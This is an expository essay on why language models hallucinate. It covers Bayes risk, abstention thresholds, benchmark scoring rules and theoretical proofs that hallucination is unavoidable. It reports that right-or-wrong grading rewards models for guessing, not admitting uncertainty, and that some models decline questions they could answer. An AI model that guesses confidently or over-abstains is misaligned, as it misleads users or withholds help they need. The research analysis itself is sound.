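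Models sometimes answer incorrectly even when the prompt contains all the information they need. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

The task is difficult partly because language models receive text in tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, so they must have learned how each token is spelled. R1's success suggests that such models can learn this. However, comparing R1 with V3 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models have different weights.

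*HalluWorld* provides a closer comparison. Its chess questions give the model either the current board or the full list of moves, and the rules of chess determine the answer. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.3% of these questions with thinking enabled and on 48.3% with it disabled. For questions that required following a long game without seeing the board, the error rates were 0% and 85.4%. The model had the same information with thinking enabled or disabled, but Liu and colleagues gave thinking models up to about 16,000 tokens to work out an answer.

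The formula for the Bayes risk does not include this work. In probability theory, if something is certain, all its logical consequences have a probability of 1. Given the word "DEEPSEEK", the answer "one" therefore has a posterior admissibility of 1 whether or not anyone has counted the letters. The formula describes an answerer that has already drawn every logical consequence of its information. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and no person or machine has it.

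We can allow for limited computation by splitting the excess risk again. Let R_C be the smallest risk that any rule can reach within the limits of a system's design and computing time. Then

excess risk = (R_C − Bayes risk) + (actual risk − R_C).

More thinking time or a better design can reduce the first term, and better training within the same limits can reduce the second. Kalai and colleagues use a similar idea when they calculate the lowest error possible for a whole family of models. Their example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same prompt beginning with "He" should end with "his mind", but the model predicts the next word from "out of" alone in both cases. If the prompts are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. The Bayes risk given the whole prompt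 is zero, but R_C is 0.5, and more training can't reduce the model's error below that.

We could also describe the trigram model's information as just the last two words. Then its Bayes risk is 0.5, and a model that reaches this limit has no excess risk. Both descriptions are correct and give the same total risk. A published split between Bayes risk and excess risk is therefore meaningful only if it specifies what counts as information and what counts as a limit on using it.

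More computation doesn't always lower the actual risk. With thinking enabled, Opus 4.6's error rate on causal gridworld questions rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. Liu and colleagues suspect that a longer simulation gives the model more chances to invent an intermediate step. On the legal questions in *HalluHard*, raising Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high lowered its error rate only from 46.2% to 44.8%.

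For some questions, no realistic amount of computation is enough. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking a model to decrypt a message. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can easily read it. The encrypted text and the published key together determine the original message, and someone with unlimited time could find it by trying every possibility. The Bayes risk of naming the message is therefore zero. But if the encryption is secure and the message is hard to guess, R_C is close to 1 for anyone without the private key.

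## When the model may decline to answer

So far, the answerer has had to name someone. A chatbot can also reply "I don't know", an abstention that makes no claim about who chairs the committee. The evaluator has to decide whether this reply is admissible.

If "I don't know" is always an admissible answer, it belongs to A(F, q) whatever the facts are, so its posterior admissibility is 1. The Bayes risk is therefore zero for every query, and a program that always prints "I don't know" achieves it without any information. In OpenAI's post about their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues respond to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable by pointing out that models can abstain when uncertain. They are right, but zero risk is not evidence that a chatbot is good, since this program achieves it too.

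If abstentions are never admissible, "I don't know" counts as an error just as a wrong name does, so a model that abstains when it lacks the information scores no better than one that guesses.

It is more useful to count abstentions separately and report coverage, the share of queries that the model answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives figures for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last row of the table follows from the others.

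| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 57% | 79% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, than GPT-5-mini, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini's error rate of 20.8% is also misleading without its coverage, because it answered only 36.8% of the questions and got more than half of those wrong.

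### When an answer is worth the risk

To decide when to abstain, we need to know how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. Let m be the highest posterior admissibility of any answer other than an abstention. Giving that answer has an expected score of

m − L(1 − m),

which is above zero exactly when m > L/(1 + L). An evaluator who wants the model to answer only when it is more than t likely to be right should therefore set L = t/(1 − t), because L/(1 + L) then equals t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

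In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow described the best rule for deciding when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify a case. The system "rejects" the case when even the most probable class isn't probable enough. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the version that minimizes expected loss.

Suppose a rule answers a query only when its best answer's probability of being right is above a threshold. No other rule with the same coverage makes fewer expected errors. If a rule answers one query but declines an equally common one on which its best answer is more likely to be right, swapping the two would reduce the expected number of errors without changing coverage. No such swap is possible with the threshold rule, because its best answer is always more likely to be right on the queries it answers than on those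 it declines.

In the committee example, the document names one person, who is the chair with probability 0.89 if the name is Ada, 0.77 if it is Ben and 0.67 if it is Cleo. The best policy depends on t as follows.

| Threshold t | Answer when the document names | Coverage | Wrong answers, share of all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Anyone | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.67 to 0.77 | Ada or Ben | 0.76 | 0.12 |
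| 0.77 to 0.89 | Ada | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Above 0.89 | No one | 0 | 0 |

At t = 0.75, an answerer who always repeats the document's name has an expected score of 0.80 − 3 × 0.20 = 0.20. One who declines when the document names Cleo is right on 0.64 of all queries and wrong on 0.12, which gives 0.64 − 3 × 0.12 = 0.28.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the system declines to answer at each threshold. When the threshold passes two thirds, the answerer declines 24% of the queries. It would have been wrong on a third of these, so wrong answers fall by 8 percentage points, from 20% to 12% of all queries. We can calculate this without knowing who chairs the committee, as long as the probabilities are correct.

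*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are inaccurate, and that separate thresholds for different classes can do better. Suppose the answerer overrates documents that name Cleo and puts her probability at 0.80 instead of 0.67. With a single threshold of 0.75, it would answer when it should decline. Raising the threshold to 0.85 for Cleo alone would correct this. Getting usable probabilities from a language model is a separate problem.

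Evaluators can also reward abstention instead of penalizing errors: 1 point for a right answer, t points for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. This is the same scale, shifted and stretched, so the threshold is still t. If we take the loss to be 1 minus this score, the best answer has an expected loss of 1 − m and an abstention has a loss of 1 − t. The smallest achievable average is

E[min(1 − m, 1 − t)].

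For the committee at t = 0.75, the minimum risk is 0.18, compared with 0.20 for always answering and 0.25 for always declining. At t = 0, the minimum is the Bayes risk for an answerer who must name someone. At t = 1, declining carries no penalty, so the minimum is zero.

Being able to abstain also makes some information more valuable. In an earlier example, Ada was the chair with probability 0.9 and Ben with probability 0.1, and a source that was right 80% of the time could never change the best answer. With a penalty of 3 for errors, that source becomes useful. When it names Ben, the probability that it was Ada drops to about 0.69, so the answerer should decline. The expected score rises from 0.60 without the source to 0.66 with it.

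### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Most tests of language models in effect set t to zero. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever the test-taker believes.

In the proof, the test-taker doesn't know the right answer, so it is unsure which of many possible graders it faces. Every possible grader gives 1 point to at least one response and 0 to every abstention. The probabilities that the grader accepts each response therefore add up to at least 1. Since there are finitely many responses, at least one has a positive probability of being accepted, and so a higher expected score than any abstention.

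A random guess at someone's birthday earns only about 1/365 of a point on average, but that is still more than zero. Better models don't remove this incentive to guess, because some answers can't be found, such as the birthday of a person who never made it public. Web search doesn't remove it either, since a model whose search has failed still does better by guessing.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a "fair" reply that may contain hallucinations gets 5 or 6 points and one that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, so an honest "I don't know"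 could easily get the lower score.

Some tests reward caution. The organization that runs one of the four leaderboards also uses a social bias test in which "I don't know" is often the right answer, for instance when the question is whether a Christian or a Muslim planted a bomb and the only evidence is that both ran away. Humanity's Last Exam reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, alongside the main score. Kalai and colleagues object that this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence would get a perfect result.

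The proof is about how to score points. It doesn't show that such scoring causes models to hallucinate, and the evidence for that claim is less direct. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, designs and algorithms, so they tend to keep whatever raises the scores. That is plausible, but the researchers don't trace any particular model's hallucinations to the way a benchmark was graded. Their other explanation, based on facts that occur only once in the training data, concerns an earlier stage of training.

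### Putting the scoring rule in the question

Some exams, such as India's JEE and formerly the American SAT, deduct points for wrong answers. Candidates know the deduction from the instructions, so they can work out when a guess is worthwhile. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for language models by stating the penalty and the confidence threshold in each question. They later called this an "open rubric". They also want it used in the main benchmarks, since developers pay less attention to specialized hallucination tests.

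Researchers had penalized errors before, but mostly without stating the penalty to the model. The larger a hidden penalty is, the more it favors cautious models over bold ones, so developers have reason to argue about its size. If the question states the penalty, a single model can do best at every level by adjusting how readily it answers.

The *Nature* article tests whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all the SimpleQA questions in February 2026. In their method, a model answers each question twice, independently, and gives the first answer if it judges that the two agree. Otherwise it abstains. The researchers tried this with the question alone and again with a scoring rule attached, using thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0 the model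 must never abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers instead.

Each cell below gives the average score without the method, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
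| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowered every model's accuracy when the question didn't state the rule, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the rule, the method improved every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9.

These results support using penalties more strongly than they support announcing them. A penalty of 1 favored the method for all four models even when it was hidden. The small gains in accuracy when the rule was stated come from choosing between two answers, which doesn't involve abstaining.

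The models' responses to the rule are better evidence for announcing it. Even without the method, stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions, down from 63.2%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instructions, but its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed about the same, fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were right, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have answered wrongly.

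But the models didn't adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so the program that always prints "I don't know" would have scored higher. An answerer with accurate probabilities who followed the threshold rule would never have a negative expected score.

The 2025 paper calls the ideal "behavioral calibration", which means that at every stated threshold, the model answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstains when it is below. An auditor can check this by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for probabilities.

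### Too much caution

Abstaining can also harm the user, who may have needed the answer. When the committee document names Cleo, declining prevents 0.08 wrong answers per query but also loses 0.16 right ones. Declining is worthwhile if the penalty for an error is three points, but not if it is only one.

We can do the same calculation for the experiment. With the bare question, the two-answer method reduced Gemini 3 Pro's right answers by about 10 percentage points and its wrong answers by about 19. Grok 4's right answers fell by about 13 points and its wrong answers by about 32. For these two models, the method is worth using if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The break-even point is even lower for the other three models. Someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz might not find the method worthwhile, but most people who look up facts probably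 would.

Tests that contain only unanswerable questions can't show whether a model is too cautious. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented names of bacterial species and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA" for unknown species. The models still gave invented answers 33.6% of the time, with individual rates from 0.5% to 92%, so permission to abstain is not enough. But a model that answered "NA" to everything would have had a perfect score. The best result, from the small model GPT-5-nano, could reflect good judgment about what it knows or just a readiness to say "NA", and only questions about real species could show which.

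Another objection is that a single threshold treats every kind of missing information alike. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The law requires two years' service, and the user has worked for fourteen months but hasn't said so. A model with a confidence threshold would either guess or decline, when it should ask how long the user has worked there. If the reply would determine the answer and asking carries a penalty of k points, then asking has an expected score of 1 − k, which is better than declining whenever k is less than 1. If the user can't supply the missing information, it is better to decline.

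Baidya trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, to choose between answering, asking and declining. It declined 58.1% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 13.3% for the best system without such training. Its hallucination rate was 33.8%, compared with 42.7% for a standard retrieval system. Baidya concludes that only training can produce this behaviour. That seems too strong as a general claim, because the models in the *Nature* experiment became more cautious when the prompt merely stated a higher threshold.

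Scoring answers only as right, wrong or declined also leaves out partial answers. When the document names Cleo, the answer "Cleo" is right with probability 0.67, which is below a threshold of 0.75, while "Cleo or Ada" is right with probability 0.875, which is above it. To score such answers, the evaluator would need to penalize wrong answers and give partial credit for vague ones, for example with Yona and colleagues' informativeness score. Kalai and colleagues accept that their scheme is too simple here, but argue that it is better than one that gives no credit for admitting uncertainty.

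### Who sets the threshold?

The right value of t depends on how much harm an error would do. As Kalai and colleagues point out, inventing the meaning of an acronym matters less than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator, and overstating that limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't specify by how much, so they don't determine t.

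Kalai and colleagues reply that a test doesn't need the true loss from a wrong answer. The confidence threshold can be arbitrary, or even random, as long as the question states it, because the test then measures whether the model can adjust to the threshold. This is convincing for benchmarks. A developer who can see that a model follows whatever threshold it is given can choose a high one for medical questions and a low one for trivia.

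But people rarely state a threshold when they talk to a chatbot, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who asks how many people an elevator can carry won't add that a wrong answer loses nine points. A model could therefore follow every announced penalty and still misjudge how much caution an ordinary question needs. Testing that would mean hiding the penalty and setting it to suit each question, so someone would still have to estimate the harm of a wrong answer.

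## What the proofs of unavoidable hallucination assume

A program that always prints "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Any proof that language models must hallucinate has to exclude this program, either by counting its reply as an error or by requiring something the program doesn't do. The published proofs variously require a model to match its training text, to say new things, to recall many facts from a limited memory, or to answer every question in some infinite class. These requirements can be reasonable, but the Bayes risk includes none of them.

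### Matching the training text

A chatbot's training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the text of a large corpus. The result is a base model, which later training turns into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues prove that base models should make errors even if the corpus contains none. They do this by showing that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognizing it.

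Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. The training text follows a distribution p, which gives no probability to errors. The base model has its own distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a member of E. The recognition task is called "Is-It-Valid". Half its test cases are valid texts drawn from p, and half are errors chosen uniformly from E. The base model serves as the classifier: it accepts a text if p̂ gives that text a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of test cases that it gets wrong, then

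err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term is δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of texts that the classifier accepts. It is the absolute difference between how often the model generates such texts and how often they occur in the training distribution.

Twice err_iiv is the share of errors that the classifier accepts plus the share of valid training text that it rejects. The model gives every accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model generates an accepted error. The share of valid text rejected is 1 − p(A), which is at most 1 − p̂(A) + δ. The term 1 − p̂(A) is the probability that the model generates a rejected text, which may be an error or a valid text. Each rejected valid text has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. Summing these terms shows that 2·err_iiv is at most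 err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the bound.

Suppose a question asks for the birthday of someone the corpus never mentions. In the training distribution, 90% of replies give the right date and 10% are "I don't know". As before, both count as valid and the other 364 dates are errors. A base model that has learned these proportions but not the date says "I don't know" 10% of the time and spreads the other 90% evenly over all 365 dates. Each date has a probability below 1/364, so the classifier accepts only "I don't know" and wrongly rejects the true date. Twice err_iiv is 0.9 and δ is zero, so the bound is 0.9 − 2/364, or about 0.895. The model's actual error rate is 0.898.

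A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. For this model 2·err_iiv is again 0.9, but the reply has a probability of 100% under the model and only 10% under the training distribution, so δ is also 0.9. The bound is then just below zero, so it excludes no error rate.

Kalai and colleagues explain why δ should be small after pretraining. If δ isn't zero, we could lower the model's cross-entropy loss by multiplying its probabilities for all the texts in A by the same well-chosen factor, then rescaling all its probabilities to sum to 1. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ. As evidence, they reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model was well calibrated and the version after reinforcement learning was less so.

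### Facts that appear once

To predict how often a base model will be wrong, Kalai and colleagues count facts that occur once. They assume that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the others, as birthdays roughly are. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of the N training examples that give the only answer in the corpus to their question. With a probability of at least 99%,

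err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays.

The errors don't have to be about the people mentioned once, because the model may have memorized those dates. Singletons matter because they indicate how much is missing from the corpus. Alan Turing estimated that the chance of the next example being new is about equal to the share of examples so far that occurred only once. If a fifth of birthday statements are singletons, about a fifth of further statements would be about people who aren't in the corpus. The proof in the *Nature* supplement uses the fact that a training algorithm can't depend on answers it never saw. As Kalai and colleagues put it, we can imagine choosing those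 answers at random after training, and no classifier can do better than chance on them.

The 20% figure needs two qualifications. First, the correction for chance shrinks slowly as the number of training examples grows, so the guaranteed error rate is only about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. Second, the singleton rate, sr, is a share of training examples, not of people. If a corpus mentions 20 people once and 80 people ten times each, a fifth of the people appear once, but the singleton rate is only 20/820, or about 2.4%.

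The bound is nearly the best possible. Kalai and colleagues show this with a simple calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above sr when N is large. The algorithm memorizes every answer in the corpus. For other questions, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise guesses uniformly.

The Bayes risk is zero if "I don't know" is admissible, so this is not a bound on it. People who write down a birthday usually know it. A calibrated model gives dates as often as they do but lacks their knowledge. If the answerer must name a date, the Bayes risk for a person missing from the corpus is 364/365, and a uniform guess achieves it. The guessing algorithm therefore makes good use of its information when it has to answer, and it can avoid its errors only if it is allowed to decline.

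Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. In the *Nature* article, they add that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". "Calibrated" here refers to the match with the training text, measured by δ. A model can have a large δ because it often abstains, and still be right as often as its stated confidence implies.

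When each question has exactly one right choice and the model can't abstain, δ drops out of the bound. With C choices, the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest misclassification rate that any classifier built from the same family of models can reach. This bound holds even for poorly calibrated models, but it is lower for a family of models that can classify more accurately.

### Saying something new

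Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration wouldn't be enough to prevent hallucination in a model that still talks about things its corpus doesn't cover. They use a framework that Kalai and Vempala introduced in 2024, in an earlier version of the singleton result. A source such as Wikipedia assigns a probability to each possible statement. Statements with a positive probability are facts, and all others are hallucinations. The corpus is a sample from the source, so everything in it is a fact. A model "innovates" if it gives a positive probability to any statement outside the corpus.

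The corpus contains no falsehoods, so a model that hallucinates must also innovate, which means giving some probability to at least one statement missing from the corpus. The converse, that a model that innovates will probably hallucinate, depends on two assumptions. Under sparsity, the source has at most K facts, a tiny share of all possible statements. Under "regular facts", all the missing statements are equally likely to be true, given the corpus. If |U| statements are missing, at most K of them are true, so each is true with probability at most K/|U|. A model that innovates therefore hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|.

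"Hallucinates" in that result means only that the model gives some falsehood a chance above zero. Another theorem shows that if a model produces unseen statements with probability g, the expected probability of a false output is at least g(1 − K/|U|). Suppose there are 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, and 10% of the model's output is new. Then on average at least 9.99% of its output is false, and with 95% confidence the share is at least 9.8%. Kalai and Vempala's bound under the same two assumptions weakens as the corpus grows, which left open whether a large enough corpus could eliminate hallucination. The new bound doesn't depend on corpus size, so a larger corpus can't make a model's new statements reliable.

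The posterior admissibility of any unseen statement is at most K/|U|, so an answerer that must say something new has a Bayes risk of at least 1 − K/|U|, while one that may repeat the corpus has a Bayes risk of zero. The framework has no prompts, so repetition is always allowed, and a chatbot that answered every question with a random sentence from its corpus would not count as hallucinating.

The assumption of regular facts is harder to accept than sparsity. Suppose a corpus contains many sums but not 4,817 + 2,306. Anyone who had learned addition would know that the answer is 7,123 and not 7,124, but the assumption makes the two equally likely. Das and Srivastava also treat a weaker version, in which the chance that an unseen statement is true may differ from the average by a limited factor. This allows for small differences, but rules of arithmetic or grammar can make some unseen statements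 almost certain.

Das and Srivastava's experiment doesn't resolve this. They trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges then decided whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed closely tracked the share that were new. But n-gram models have little ability to infer, and the judges assessed the form of the texts, not their truth. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

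### Remembering with too few bits

A model can also be wrong about facts that its corpus did contain. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* isolates this problem by assuming that conditions are otherwise ideal. In its setup, n claims chosen at random from a large universe of plausible claims are true, and the rest are false. The model sees every true claim in training. If it remembered them all, it could accept each one and reject the rest.

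The model gives each claim a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be true. Let μ_K be the distribution of scores for facts and μ_N the distribution for false claims. The paper proves that, as false claims come to outnumber facts without limit, the memory required for these scores is at least

KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) bits per fact.

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average over facts of the base-2 logarithm of a score's probability under μ_K divided by its probability under μ_N. It is large when facts and false claims get very different scores. The result is a rate-distortion theorem, which gives the storage required for a given level of accuracy. If a model accepts every fact and also a share β of false claims, the formula gives log₂(1/β) bits per fact.

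The paper proves that, under log loss, the best use of limited memory is to give all the facts the same high score, give that score to some false claims as well, and give the other false claims zero. Forgetting some facts or being unsure about everything is not optimal. Because some false claims have the same score as the facts, no threshold can remove them without also removing the facts.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* tests this on small networks trained to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters. Some false strings got scores as high as the true ones. In the main test, the score distributions were about 12% above the theoretical minimum in bits. They were 14–22% above it when a larger pretrained model learned 10,000 ID numbers or book numbers.

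Real knowledge also includes rules, which take up memory too. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, divide what a model retains into information about rules, information about arbitrary facts, and a record of which examples it happened to see. Let C be the total budget, C_rule the part needed to recover the rules, C_gen a minimum for the record of examples, and n₁ the number of arbitrary facts. If the model accepts all these facts and they are a tiny share of all claims, it must accept at least this share of false claims:

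β ≥ 2^(−(C − C_rule − C_gen)/n₁),

with the budget in bits.

Suppose a model has 10,000 bits to store 1,000 arbitrary facts and nothing else. That is 10 bits per fact, so it accepts at least 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%, of false claims. If there are a billion false claims, it accepts at least about a million of them alongside the 1,000 facts. If the model also needs 4,000 of its bits for rules, only 6 bits per fact remain, and the minimum rises to 2⁻⁶, or about 1.6%.

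Forgetting some of the facts is an effective way to reduce hallucination. Another bound in the same paper covers a model that accepts only some of the facts. With 10 bits of memory per fact, accepting half the facts instead of all of them lowers the minimum share of false claims accepted from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4 million. A model that rejects everything accepts no false claims and needs no memory.

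These results are closer to the Bayes risk than the calibration bound is, because they apply to every possible way of using the weights and the limit comes from information the weights lack. But they fix how many facts the model must accept, so they bound the risk only at a given coverage. They don't apply to retrieval, which adds information from outside the weights.

Perfect accuracy requires infinite memory only in the limit where the number of false claims is infinite. A birthday has 365 possible values, so about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365) are enough to store one exactly. The small networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and large models have billions of parameters. *Space-Optimality* responds that training discourages pure memorization and that language and reasoning compete for the same space. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish how much memory a real chatbot devotes to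 birthdays.

Xu and colleagues found some evidence of competition when they trained small models on artificial relations like those in a family tree, where a rule might combine "father" and "mother" into "grandmother". At a fixed model size, models trained with more rules accepted more false claims, and the problem was smaller in larger models. They acknowledge that these experiments are only qualitative and didn't measure the separate kinds of information.

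### Facts chosen to defeat the model

The most general claims that hallucination is inevitable come from computability theory, which studies what programs can calculate given unlimited time and memory. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that always produces an output, and the truth as a function f that gives one correct output for each input. In this framework, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from that of f on at least one input.

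Their proof uses a diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. We number all the models of some kind, including every stage of their training, and all the possible questions. We then construct the truth so that each model is wrong on the question with its own number. Here is an example with three models and three questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
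|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Ada** | Ben | Ada |
| Model 2 | Cleo | **Ada** | Ada |
| Model 3 | Ben | Ben | **Cleo** |
| Constructed truth | Ben | Cleo | Ada |

The true answer to question i differs from model i's answer, so every model is wrong at least once. The same construction works for an infinite list of models. If the true answer to question i instead differs from the answers of all the models up to number i, every model is wrong infinitely often. Model 5, for example, is wrong on question 5 and every later one.

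*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the argument to questions with many correct answers by defining the truth at each diagonal point as every output except the model's most probable one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also builds on the argument, calling hallucination inevitable for any learning system in an open-ended domain.

However, the proof starts with a list of models and then defines a truth that they get wrong. It doesn't show that models must be wrong about birthdays, or about anything else that people ask. For any computable truth, the program that calculates it is always right. If the truth defined in the proof is computable, its program just can't be on the list. The argument also has no direct bearing on the Bayes risk, which averages over possible facts according to their posterior probability. A set of facts built to defeat one model may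 have almost no probability.

The 2024 proof defines f(s) as the only correct output for the input s, which excludes abstention. Kalai and colleagues' database with a calculator never hallucinates by their definition, which admits "I don't know", but by the 2024 definition it hallucinates whenever it gives that answer and f gives something else. The disagreement is about the definition rather than the mathematics, so the program is not a counterexample to the 2024 proof.

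### Abstention and questions about proofs

In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) considers programs that can answer "yes", "no" or "abstain", and counts only wrong definite answers as hallucinations. A program that must always answer yes or no will be wrong on some questions in any undecidable class. This follows from results of the 1930s, such as Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. A program that may abstain can avoid all errors, so Imamura asks how many questions it can still be guaranteed to answer.

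The result uses pairs of computably inseparable sets. Two sets A and B are computably inseparable if they have no members in common but no program that always halts can sort every member of A from every member of B. Suppose such a program output "yes" for every question in A and "no" for every question in B, and either abstained or gave any answer on the remaining questions. The set of questions for which it outputs "yes" would contain all of A and none of B, and running the program would determine which questions are in that set. This contradicts inseparability, so no such program exists.

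Imamura's example comes from formal theories of arithmetic. Let A be the set of sentences that a theory can prove, and B the set that it can refute. These sets are inseparable for any consistent theory that is strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem and whose axioms a program can list. So no program that always halts can answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on sentences that are neither.

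The obstacle depends on having to reply in finite time. A program could search all possible proofs until it proved or refuted the statement in question. It would eventually answer every question the theory settles, but run forever on the others instead of abstaining. The obstacle also disappears in decidable theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication.

The Bayes risk doesn't capture this limit. It is zero for someone who has the axioms, because they determine which sentences are provable. The limit is computational, like the difficulty of decrypting a message, except that no amount of computing time would remove it. Imamura presents it as a worst-case result that gives no error rates, and says that it involves no new theorem of computability theory. The result is useful because it shows that permission to abstain turns the limit into one on coverage rather than removing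 it.

### Infinitely many errors, almost never encountered

Suzuki and colleagues accept the diagonal argument's conclusion and strengthen it. They construct a single truth on which every possible program is wrong infinitely often. (That truth can't be computable, because a program that computed it would always be right.) But they deny that this matters in practice, because an infinite set of questions can have a very small probability.

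Suppose users ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and all the others wrongly makes infinitely many errors, but users ask those other questions less than one time in a million.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that something similar is always possible. For any truth and any distribution of questions, a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as we like, given enough good data. They compare this with information theory, where engineers ignore a large set of possible messages if its total probability is small enough. They accept that such errors may not be negligible in every application.

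The training method in the proof, the Rote Memorizer, stores every question in the training data with its answer and returns an empty string for any other question. It works because, with enough data, users will rarely ask a question it hasn't stored. Suzuki and colleagues don't suggest that anyone use it, but it shows how much the theorem assumes about the data.

The training questions must come from the same distribution as the users' questions. Every training answer must also be acceptable, which Suzuki and colleagues call a strong assumption. They say it would be enough for the most frequent answer to each question to be acceptable, but even this condition fails when the most frequent answer is a misconception.

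The amount of data is a more serious problem. Suppose questions use 26 letters and a space, and 99.5% of them are at most 20 characters long. The formula then requires more than 10³⁴ training examples for 99% confidence that the hallucination risk is below 1%. The Rote Memorizer would also have to store these examples, which the theorem allows because it puts no limit on memory.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that, unless we assume something about the structure of language, the data requirement grows exponentially whatever the training method. With too little data, for every training method there is some truth and some distribution of questions for which the expected hallucination risk is at least one half. Real language has regularities that a model can learn, so they don't conclude that real models need this much data. But the theorem doesn't use those regularities, so it gives no reason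 to expect a low risk from a realistic corpus.

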